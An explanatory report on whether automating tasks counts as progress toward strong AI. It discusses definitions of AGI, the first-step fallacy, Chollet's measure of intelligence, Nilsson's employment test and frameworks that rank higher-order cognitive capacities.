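# Reasoning, planning, judgement and creativity as the test of strong AI, and why they resist automation

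## Strong AI, task automation and the claim that separates them

Strong AI is a machine with the full range of human intellectual capacities. Task automation, which is much older, means having a machine do a specified piece of work that a person used to do, by whatever method. Blaise Pascal built a machine that added and subtracted in about 1642, and Gottfried Leibniz followed some thirty years later with one that could also multiply and divide, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. Few people would call either machine a step toward an artificial mathematician. Some writers take a similar view of today's far more capable software, arguing that automating tasks, however many, is not progress toward strong AI until machines can also reason, plan, judge and create.

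### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" with a different meaning in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He distinguished two views of how computers relate to the mind. On the "weak" view, a computer is a tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. On the "strong" view, a suitably programmed computer is a mind that literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them.

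Searle rejected the strong view with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, alone in a closed room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he would pass out answers as good as a native speaker's. He would be carrying out a program perfectly without understanding Chinese, so he concluded that carrying out a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

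The later meaning concerns how much a machine can do. In 2005 the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil wrote in Forbes of "strong" AI as machine intelligence "with the full range of human intelligence" (The Kurzweil Library, *Long Live AI*, 2005). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two questions behind these meanings, which are whether machines can think at all and whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. The answers can differ. A machine might do every kind of intellectual work as well as a person and still, if Searle is right, understand none of it. One with a real but feeble mind, perhaps comparable to an insect's, would satisfy Searle's definition but fall far short of Kurzweil's. From here on, "strong AI" has the later meaning unless attributed to Searle.

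### AGI and narrow AI

Most people now call strong AI in the later sense artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, preferred it partly because "strong AI" could be confused with Searle's use of the phrase, according to a CogSci Summaries digest of his 2007 article. He also had doubts about "human-level AI", because humans might not have the smartest minds and the human level is hard to define.

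Definitions of AGI share a general idea but differ in how they measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. Since 2018, OpenAI has defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that such a definition reduces social, engineering and scientific questions to an economic measure.

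How automation relates to strong AI depends on how strong AI is measured. If AGI means the ability to outperform people at most paid work, then automating paid work brings AGI closer by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues instead measure abilities, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

Narrow AI is competent only at the task, or family of tasks, that its makers built or trained it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of ranking web search results, classifying species of animals and playing chess. A narrow system can still be powerful. Kurzweil, quoted in Treder's *Advanced Human Intelligence* (2005), used the word "narrow" for machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", such as routing email or diagnosing heart disease. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) treats generality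 and level of ability as separate dimensions, on which a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

### Doing the task without the thinking

A machine can take over a task, such as route planning, without anything like the thinking that a person used for it. London's licensed taxi drivers must memorise a network of more than 26,000 streets. In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (2025), Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues studied how these drivers plan a journey. The researchers gave 43 drivers a starting point and a destination and asked them to call out the streets and turns in order (Champalimaud Foundation, *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies*, 2025). They timed the silence before the first street and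 the pause before each later one.

Judging by the timings, the drivers seem to have used the opening silence to settle the complicated junctions, some of them far along the route. They then filled in the rest as they spoke, rather than working out the streets in order as one might expect. Response times are only indirect evidence of what somebody is thinking, but many people will recognise the pattern from planning a trip, where they deal with the awkward part first because the rest depends on it.

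A program can find the fastest route using only arithmetic. In the standard textbook method, it stores the map as a list of junctions and the travel times between neighbouring ones. It first records the time from the starting point to each adjacent junction. It then takes the junction with the shortest recorded time that is not yet final, treats that time as final, and works out the times to its neighbours by way of it, replacing any recorded time that is longer. It repeats this until the destination's time is final, then traces the route backwards. It does all this without singling out any junction as awkward. With two ways to turn at each of 30 steps, there are 2<sup>30</sup> possible routes, a little over a billion, but the program doesn't have to list them because it keeps only the best time for each junction.

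This is planning only in a thin sense, because somebody has to supply every street and travel time beforehand, and the same program cannot plan a wedding or work out whether the journey is worth making. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) distinguishes reproducing the outcome of intelligent behaviour from producing intelligence, and argues that engineers achieved the first partly by adapting the world to their machines. He calls this "enveloping", after the term for the space a robot can reach. A digital street map is such an envelope, since it represents a city in a form that a simple procedure can handle.

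### Language models, agents and benchmarks

The present dispute centres on the large language model, a program that takes in and produces text, and that learns to do so from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The model is a network of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in vast amounts of text. Wrong predictions lead to small adjustments, and over weeks or months the model learns grammar and a great deal about the world. The second stage includes training by trial and error. The model attempts tasks and earns a reward when an attempt passes an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code runs, or when human raters prefer it. The reward makes similar attempts more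 likely. Developers have used this stage to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. An agent is an AI system that can pursue a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight. Today it is usually a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and a memory. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems, such as a set of graduate-level science questions.

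### The separation thesis

The claim that task automation and strong AI are separate matters has no settled name, so this report calls it "the separation thesis". Floridi held a similar view in 2011, soon after IBM's question-answering system Watson beat its human opponents on the quiz show Jeopardy! He thought the victory showed only that "artefacts can be smart without being intelligent".

1. Strong AI requires the full range of human intellectual capacities, and that range includes the higher-order capacities, which direct or evaluate other thinking: reasoning, planning, judgement and creativity.
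2. A machine can do a task without having the higher-order capacities that a person uses to do it.
3. What is true of one task is true of many: machines could take over any number of tasks and still lack these capacities.
4. A development is progress toward strong AI only if it gives machines higher-order capacities that they lacked before.
5. Therefore, automating tasks, however many, is not progress toward strong AI unless machines also acquire higher-order capacities.

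The conclusion follows almost entirely from premise 4, which premise 1 motivates. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to show that the conclusion has some application. If nobody could automate a large number of tasks without also automating reasoning and judgement, the thesis would be true but would apply to nothing. The route finder supports premise 2. Premise 3 goes much further, from some tasks to any number of them.

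Premise 4 depends on the meaning of "progress toward", which can mean at least three things. An insurance company whose software now settles all its routine claims can serve as an example.

- **Constitutive reading:** task automation is no part of strong AI. *The claims software is not a strong AI with some pieces still missing.*
- **Evidential reading:** task automation is no sign that strong AI is near. *The success of the claims software is no reason to expect strong AI any sooner.*
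- **Causal reading:** task automation does not help to bring strong AI about. *Building and selling the claims software does nothing to help anyone build strong AI.*

A person can accept one of these readings and reject another. Somebody might think automation is a good sign that strong AI is coming, as a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, without thinking that automation is part of strong AI or causes it. Somebody else might deny that the claims software is a sign of anything but accept that its profits pay for research. The evidential reading is related to what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as the first stretch of a continuous road to the goal. The numbered argument expresses the constitutive reading most directly. The other two readings require rewriting premise 4 to be about signs or causes, and each version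 then needs its own defence.

### Why the question has force now

For most of the history of computing, the thesis was easy to believe because the machines that automated tasks were plainly narrow. By 2026, language models were doing a large share of software and office work, and the same model could move from one kind of job to another. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested a new Anthropic model that autumn and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told it to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about coming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. He also had it find an open question in his own field, gather the data and write a paper. This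 took less than an hour of his time, and he estimated that it would have taken months of human work.

Mollick's working definition of AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He judged that the model "almost" met this definition and called it "Jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities still fell well behind people's in some parts of many tasks. He found some of this unevenness in taste and judgement. The research paper ran to 182 pages because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. These are one person's trials, and he stopped the business before it could make or lose any money, but they show why automation can no longer be pictured as one machine for each task.

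Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived after an Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's model Claude, completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange.

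Two months earlier, OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra had set off a similar argument about AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found no clear framework for measuring progress toward it.

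Researchers who have thought about AGI for years disagree just as widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models. He argued that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters it can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He says it lets him get more done but still lacks a creative spark.

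## The case for and against counting task automation as progress

### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had applied it in the 1960s to the optimism of AI researchers. According to Dreyfus, these researchers believed that they had been "inching along a continuum" toward AI and that any improvement, however trivial, therefore counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

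A monkey climbing a tree gets perhaps 50 metres nearer to the moon, which is about 384,000 kilometres away, but it can climb no further than the top of the tree. The analogy best fits the evidential reading of the separation thesis, because early success with a method indicates later success only if the method keeps working. It also gives the causal reading some support, because practice at climbing trees doesn't help build a rocket.

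Some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and in 1919 two British airmen flew nonstop across the Atlantic. An observer who called the 1903 flight a step toward crossing the ocean would have been right. Pointing out the first-step fallacy removes a reason to expect strong AI soon, but gives no reason to expect it late. To argue that it will come late, a critic has to name an obstacle that will defeat the present method. Dreyfus named common sense, the everyday understanding of things and people that nobody has to be taught in school.

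The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell updated the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are three systems that people had hailed as first steps: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997; IBM's Watson; and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

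Mitchell places these within a long history of disappointment. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by specialists. These often failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they had never thought to write down. Neural networks learned from examples instead, but they often learned shortcuts, statistical patterns that gave the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and failed elsewhere.

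The history is good evidence that success at one task is a poor predictor of success at others, but weaker evidence about where a particular method will stop improving. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that no one yet knew how to give machines common sense. If models built in much the same way as GPT-3 have since acquired it, then GPT-3 was a step towards common sense rather than a dead end. They seem to have acquired a good deal of it. The model that Mollick tested in 2026 selected upcoming park and water projects to report to equipment sales reps, which would be hard to do without some everyday knowledge of what towns buy and what sales reps want to know.

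Even narrow work can help with later work. An online reply to Mitchell, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, points out that DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, to MuZero, which learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and a range of Atari video games as well. This is evidence against the strict causal reading, that automating one task does nothing to bring about strong AI, but it is fairly weak evidence because all of these tasks are games. The reviewer also accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, since researchers tend to fit their methods to the task at hand.

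### Replacing thought with something else

*Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020) uses household examples to question the idea that AI is whatever ends up automating human thought. A person making toast over a fire watches the bread, judges how brown it is and moves it nearer or further away, while a toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source for a fixed time. People clean an oven by recognising different materials and planning how to remove some of them, whereas a self-cleaning oven gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes detailed knowledge of rabbits. A rabbit mould has all of that knowledge in its shape, but nobody would call it artificial intelligence.

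Grace's explanation is mostly economic. A person could make toast without any judgement by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating the one that turned out well. This would waste bread, which has usually been scarcer than intelligence. If a task comes up often enough, though, it is worth designing a tool to fit it, and people can then use their intelligence for something else. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, adds that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did.

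In 1958, Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. A little later in the same paper, they cautioned that there might be a trick to chess as unlike human thinking as the wheel is unlike the leg, though they saw no sign of one. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes both the claim and the caution. Deep Blue later won largely by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which is not how people play.

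The toaster supports the constitutive reading because it contains none of the toast-maker's judgement. It also supports the evidential reading, because if people automate each task by the cheapest means, the number of automated tasks is a poor guide to machines' ability to think. It gives less support to the causal reading, since Grace's tools free people's intelligence for other work, which could include AI research.

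She limits her argument to automation that comes before computers that "can act very similarly to brains". Once flexible machine thinking is cheap, there is less reason to design a special tool for every task. A mould is also worth making only if the task keeps coming back in the same form. Letters of complaint don't, because one customer has lost a parcel and the next has been charged twice and is also moving house. If a machine can answer such letters without anyone standardising them first, the toaster is no longer a good model for it.

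The work needed to add another task also helps show whether automating tasks counts as progress towards strong AI. If each system is built for a single task, the thousandth task needs a new design just as the first did, whereas a flexible system might need only a sentence of instruction.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A defender of the thesis could reply that a language model is an enormous collection of moulds, made by training instead of in a workshop. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) provides the best argument for suspecting this. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, holds that a machine's skill at a task shows little about its intelligence, because its developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the machine a huge amount of practice.

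One of his examples is a lookup table. Suppose a developer records a good move for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move stored beside it. With enough entries, this program could play any video game well and cope with slightly unfamiliar situations. But adding entries would never make it better at dealing with something really new.

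Chollet thought that the AI systems of 2019 were often like this. OpenAI had trained a system called OpenAI Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of playing the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it within a few days.

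In people, skill is usually evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program doesn't have this history, and Chollet uses the difference to answer the complaint that critics dismiss any task as "not thinking" once a computer can do it. In his view, the achievement did take intelligence, but that intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote the program, and the program itself is no more intelligent than the paper on which somebody has written a proof.

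He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Take two systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that nobody told them about in advance. The more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. In outline, each task contributes to a system's score as follows:

skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

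The score is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. The difficulty of generalising is the fraction of a good solution, between 0 and 1, that the system cannot get from what it started with or from the simplest method that worked during training. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

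Suppose two systems both start with prior knowledge of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), which is 1. The second learns more slowly and needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), which is 0.5. A third system, with the whole solution built in, scores 0 however well it performs, because it has nothing left to generalise. In the full version, skill is an average of the scores that a system's solution earns when tested on the task. Chollet measures difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way of scoring real systems.

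Chollet's objection to testing systems on many tasks bears directly on premise 3 of the separation thesis, the step from one task to any number of them. Researchers had begun to use large batteries of tasks in the hope of measuring something more general than a single skill. Chollet argues that the developers still know the tasks in advance and can prepare for every one. A longer list covers more skills but still measures only skill at particular tasks.

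In 2019 Chollet accepted something close to all three readings: that skill is not intelligence, that a machine's skill is no sign of intelligence, and that building systems that win by sheer quantity of data "does not teach us anything about achieving flexibility and generality". The last, causal claim has held up least well. OpenAI Five and today's language models both come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and the language models are far more flexible. Chollet allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalise better, but he insisted that high skill alone could not show it. Researchers would have to measure how a system copes with tasks that neither it nor its developers had met. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC, now in its third version, to do this.

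*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence can be fully reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test such as ARC may end up measuring aptitude for one type of puzzle. By contrast, it finds some performance-based definitions of AGI so loose that existing systems would meet them. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

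Using his definition to defend the separation thesis raises a further problem. A machine might have to read a million times as much as any person to learn what people know, but then be able to do everything people can do. It would have learned very inefficiently, but it would still be strong AI, because strong AI depends on what a machine can do, not on how much data it needed to get there. Such a machine would have to be good at learning new things, since people are, but that would be one ability among many.

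### Counting jobs

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, argued that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the work people do for pay. He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" that would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of jobs machines could do acceptably.

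Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces part of Nilsson's argument, including a sample of the jobs he had in mind. The sample includes dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper, paralegal, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected some of his colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these, and he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

Nilsson later adjusted his test to ask whether people could automate a job, whether or not they had done so. One reason was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, leaned toward Nilsson's test over three others, including one in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. It suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence.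 It admitted that this would be a little unfair, since probably no human could pass them all.

If Nilsson's measure is right, the constitutive reading is wrong, because every job that machines become able to do is already a piece of strong AI. But his measure counts whole jobs rather than tasks. A self-cleaning oven does one of a housekeeper's tasks, while the housekeeper also has to decide whether the papers on the floor are rubbish and what to do about a guest who is still asleep at noon. Engineers can often avoid the need for judgement by choosing a task carefully, but avoiding it across a whole job is much harder. A defender of the separation thesis could therefore accept much of Nilsson's test.

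The fraction of jobs automated is also less informative than it looks. Engineers are likely to start with the jobs that are easiest to automate, so automating 60 percent of jobs might mean solving much less than 60 percent of the problem. The last few jobs could need abilities that none of the others did.

Nilsson argued for reaching human-level AI through general-purpose systems that could learn, and that people could teach, to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than by building a separate machine for each job. These systems would start with a fairly small set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. Chollet has similar ideas about what to build, although he and Nilsson disagree about what to count as progress.

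### A thousand programs or one

Two insurance companies could automate the same 1,000 office tasks equally well, one with 1,000 separate programs and the other with a single program that learned to do them all. An inspector who watched them work for a day would find no difference, and they would score the same on Nilsson's fraction. If a new law then created another task, the first company would have to commission a new program, and its existing programs would be no help. The second might only have to show its program the new form and a few worked examples.

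Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, complains in a footnote that the usual contrast between narrow AI and AGI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. Either ability can exist without much of the other. A newborn baby can learn an enormous amount but do almost nothing, while the first company's thousand programs can do a great deal but learn almost nothing.

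The first company's collection is similar to what MIRI calls "Kludge AI". If a team combined many of the best narrow programs into one system, it would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI points out that most people are also bad or mediocre at most things, and much better than average, though not superhuman, at only a few. The Kludge AI would lack the ability to deal with fairly arbitrary problems and to use what it had learned about one kind of problem to solve another.

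Mitchell's list of supposed first steps looks weakest on GPT-3. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training, whereas Deep Blue could not have learned even checkers that way.

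The reviewer who brought up AlphaGo made a similar point with invented numbers. If a chess program has 0.001 percent of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1 percent, GPT-3 seems to have almost all of the way left to go, but it is already a thousand times better than the chess program and needs to become only a hundred times better. People who agree about what a system can do may therefore disagree about how far it has come, depending on whether they expect progress to come in fixed amounts or in multiples.

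Putting all thousand tasks into one program doesn't settle the matter, however. The second company's developers might have trained the program on each task separately, with a vast amount of practice at each. Even Chollet's lookup table could contain a thousand tasks. In that case the company would have the equivalent of a thousand separate programs, which a 1,001st task would reveal. A better test would use tasks that nobody thought of until after the training had finished, and would record how much help the program needed with them. It would also measure whether learning some tasks had made others easier to learn. An inspector who doesn't know what the developers trained the program on can't determine these things from its performance on the original thousand.

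Carlsmith observes that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can behave like a fairly general one. But someone or something has to divide up the work, choose a program for each part, and notice when none of them is suitable. If an office manager coordinates the programs, a person is still doing much of the planning and judgement. But if another program coordinates them, the company has automated some planning and judgement, and the separation thesis no longer applies to the whole arrangement.

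Carlsmith also asks which kind of system people will want to build. Specialised tools are often better at their own jobs (a good torch is better than the one in a phone), yet most people would rather carry a phone than a bag of separate devices, and a company would rather not buy new robots every time it redesigns its factory. Some work, such as designing a good railway system, may offer too few examples for a machine to learn it directly, so developers might have to build a general learner first and then teach it the job. Something like this had already happened with GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text of all kinds before people adapted it to particular tasks such as writing code. If this is often the cheapest way to automate work, the demand for automation helps to pay for general learners, and the causal reading is false.

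The constitutive and evidential readings, then, hold up well for a thousand separate programs but are much harder to defend for one program that can learn the next task by itself. It is a little odd that this difference depends on learning, which is not one of the four capacities in the separation thesis. A defender might answer that learning an unfamiliar job requires reasoning about it and judging what matters, so a good learner must have at least some of the four. A critic could agree and conclude instead that training a machine on enough tasks is a way of giving it those capacities. The physicist David Deutsch goes further than the defender and denies, for reasons to do with creativity, that progress in AI is progress toward AGI at all.

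### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the usual picture of AI progress as movement along a line from narrow AI, through human intelligence, to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a great many of both, and no correct way to weigh them against each other. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

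Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that hardly any person would make. Their main example is the adversarial image. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognised the original will give the altered version a ridiculous label. Mitchell took such errors as evidence that neural networks do not understand their data, at least in the human sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree, citing 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which indicated that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them, but nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

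Mitchell and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that there is no single continuum, but they draw opposite conclusions. Mitchell holds that a narrow success is not a step toward general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single path to general intelligence and no sharp break between narrow and general. On their view, a system that gains the ability to achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments has become somewhat more general, even if it can't do any of the new things the way a person would. This is a serious challenge to the constitutive reading, although a toaster's gain in generality would be tiny.

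Their view also limits what either side can conclude from a single result. Neither a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor a silly mistake can show on its own whether a machine has broad intellectual abilities. Evidence from many different tasks would count for more. LeCun's complaint about driving is harder to dismiss than a silly mistake because it compares how quickly people and machines learn, and slow learning could hold a machine back in many kinds of work. Still, driving is a single physical skill, so the comparison is limited evidence about broad intellectual abilities.

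Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using human beings as the standard, since people are also good at an odd selection of things. The objection has less force against a definition of strong AI that openly takes human abilities as its target. But in their account of strange intelligence, machines will probably keep having weak spots where people do better, as long as they work differently from us. If that is right, a machine could surpass everyone alive at most intellectual work and still fall short of strong AI by that definition, because of a few things that an ordinary person finds easy.

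## What makes a capacity higher-order

Defenders of the separation thesis need a reason for singling out reasoning, planning, judgement and creativity. People can also see, remember, walk and recognise voices, and a machine without those abilities would lack much of what people can do. Calling the four capacities "higher-order" implies a ranking, but educators and psychologists have ranked mental abilities in several ways and disagree about what belongs at the top.

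### Complexity, control and generality

In 1956 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and a group of university examiners published a classification of what teachers want students to be able to do. Their six levels, from simple to complex, were knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They thought each level depended on the ones below it, since a student can't apply Ohm's law without understanding it, or understand it without remembering it. In 2001 Lorin Anderson, David Krathwohl and colleagues changed the list to remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. They put creating at the top because they considered making something new more complex than assessing something that already exists. They treated planning as a part of creating that comes between thinking up possibilities and producing the result.

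Bloom's order fits the way people are taught better than it fits machines. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), they gave it full marks for writing but none for recognising letters within words. Children have to learn letters before they can write. A machine's success at a complex task is therefore weak evidence that it can do the simpler tasks people learn first.

Psychologists who study executive functions, the abilities people use to manage their other abilities, rank abilities by control. A driver who means to stop at the chemist on the way home has to keep that in mind, resist taking the usual turning and, if the road is closed, think of another way. These tasks use working memory, inhibition and cognitive flexibility respectively, which Adele Diamond treats as the three core executive functions in her 2013 review. In her account, people build reasoning, problem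 solving and planning from them.

Control can fail while other abilities survive. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain who did well on intelligence tests. They did much worse than healthy people when given a short list of errands to run on a shopping street and a few rules to follow, although no single errand was difficult. The sample was small, but the patients' problem resembles that of an office with a thousand good programs and nobody to coordinate them.

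A third ranking, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, is based on statistics about which test scores rise and fall together across large numbers of people. If people who are good at one kind of puzzle are usually good at another, the two puzzles probably draw on a shared ability. John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results in this way. The model has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones such as visual processing above them, and general intelligence at the top, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. "Higher" here only means "more general". The method is also likely to miss abilities that people use where there are no agreed answers, as they often do with judgement, because psychologists usually need agreed answers to score a test.

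The separation thesis is mainly about control. Even when a machine does the tasks, somebody still has to decide which tasks to give it and whether it has done them well.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing machines with people across ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about, monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties, which need several of the basic ones at once. The comparison covers only what a system can accomplish, not how it does so.

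The term "higher-order" appears in one definition of executive functions, which include setting goals and keeping to them, planning, suppressing habits, switching between ways of thinking and resolving conflicts between goals. Reasoning is a separate faculty.

None of the ten faculties is called judgement. Parts of it appear under other names, such as resolving conflicts between goals, estimating how likely an answer is to be right, and understanding social norms. Another part is not on the list, because Burnell and colleagues class a system's willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values as "propensities", meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. The distinction is sensible, but judgement involves both ability and propensity. A surgeon who can state the exact risk of an operation but doesn't much care about it has bad judgement, and might still do well on all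 ten.

Burnell and colleagues discuss creativity but don't test for it separately, since researchers still disagree about how to define and measure it. Creative work is commonly defined as both new and of high quality, but quality is subjective, varies between fields, and is especially hard to assess in something wholly new. Novelty and quality may also be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They would therefore test abilities that contribute to creativity, including flexibility, knowledge of the world and problem solving. This is reasonable, although someone could have all of these abilities and never produce anything original.

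Testers first give the system many tasks aimed at particular faculties, keeping the tasks private so that it can't have seen the answers in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. Beating 99 percent of people on all ten would be far more impressive, but the researchers would still want more evidence before drawing conclusions, because no sample covers everything people can do. Most adults have never chosen a research problem, for example, so a system could beat them at it without being good at it.

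The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests were scarce for several faculties, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps. These included executive functions and metacognition, the two faculties most concerned with directing and evaluating thought.

### A single score for AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues scored real systems on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, adapting tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and seven out of ten for reasoning, but none for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the definition's official website still listed only these two models, so newer models had no official score.

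Planning is worth one point in a hundred. The sample question is about a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights connect London with each of the other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik, so London has to come in the middle. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, so Bucharest comes last. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days must count towards both cities. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The solver doesn't have to choose which cities to visit, how long to stay in each, or whom to meet and when.

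Creativity and judgement also get little space. Listing as many uses of a pencil as possible, a classic exercise from creativity research, appears under memory retrieval. The only item with "judgment" in its name is about music and includes deciding which of two notes is higher.

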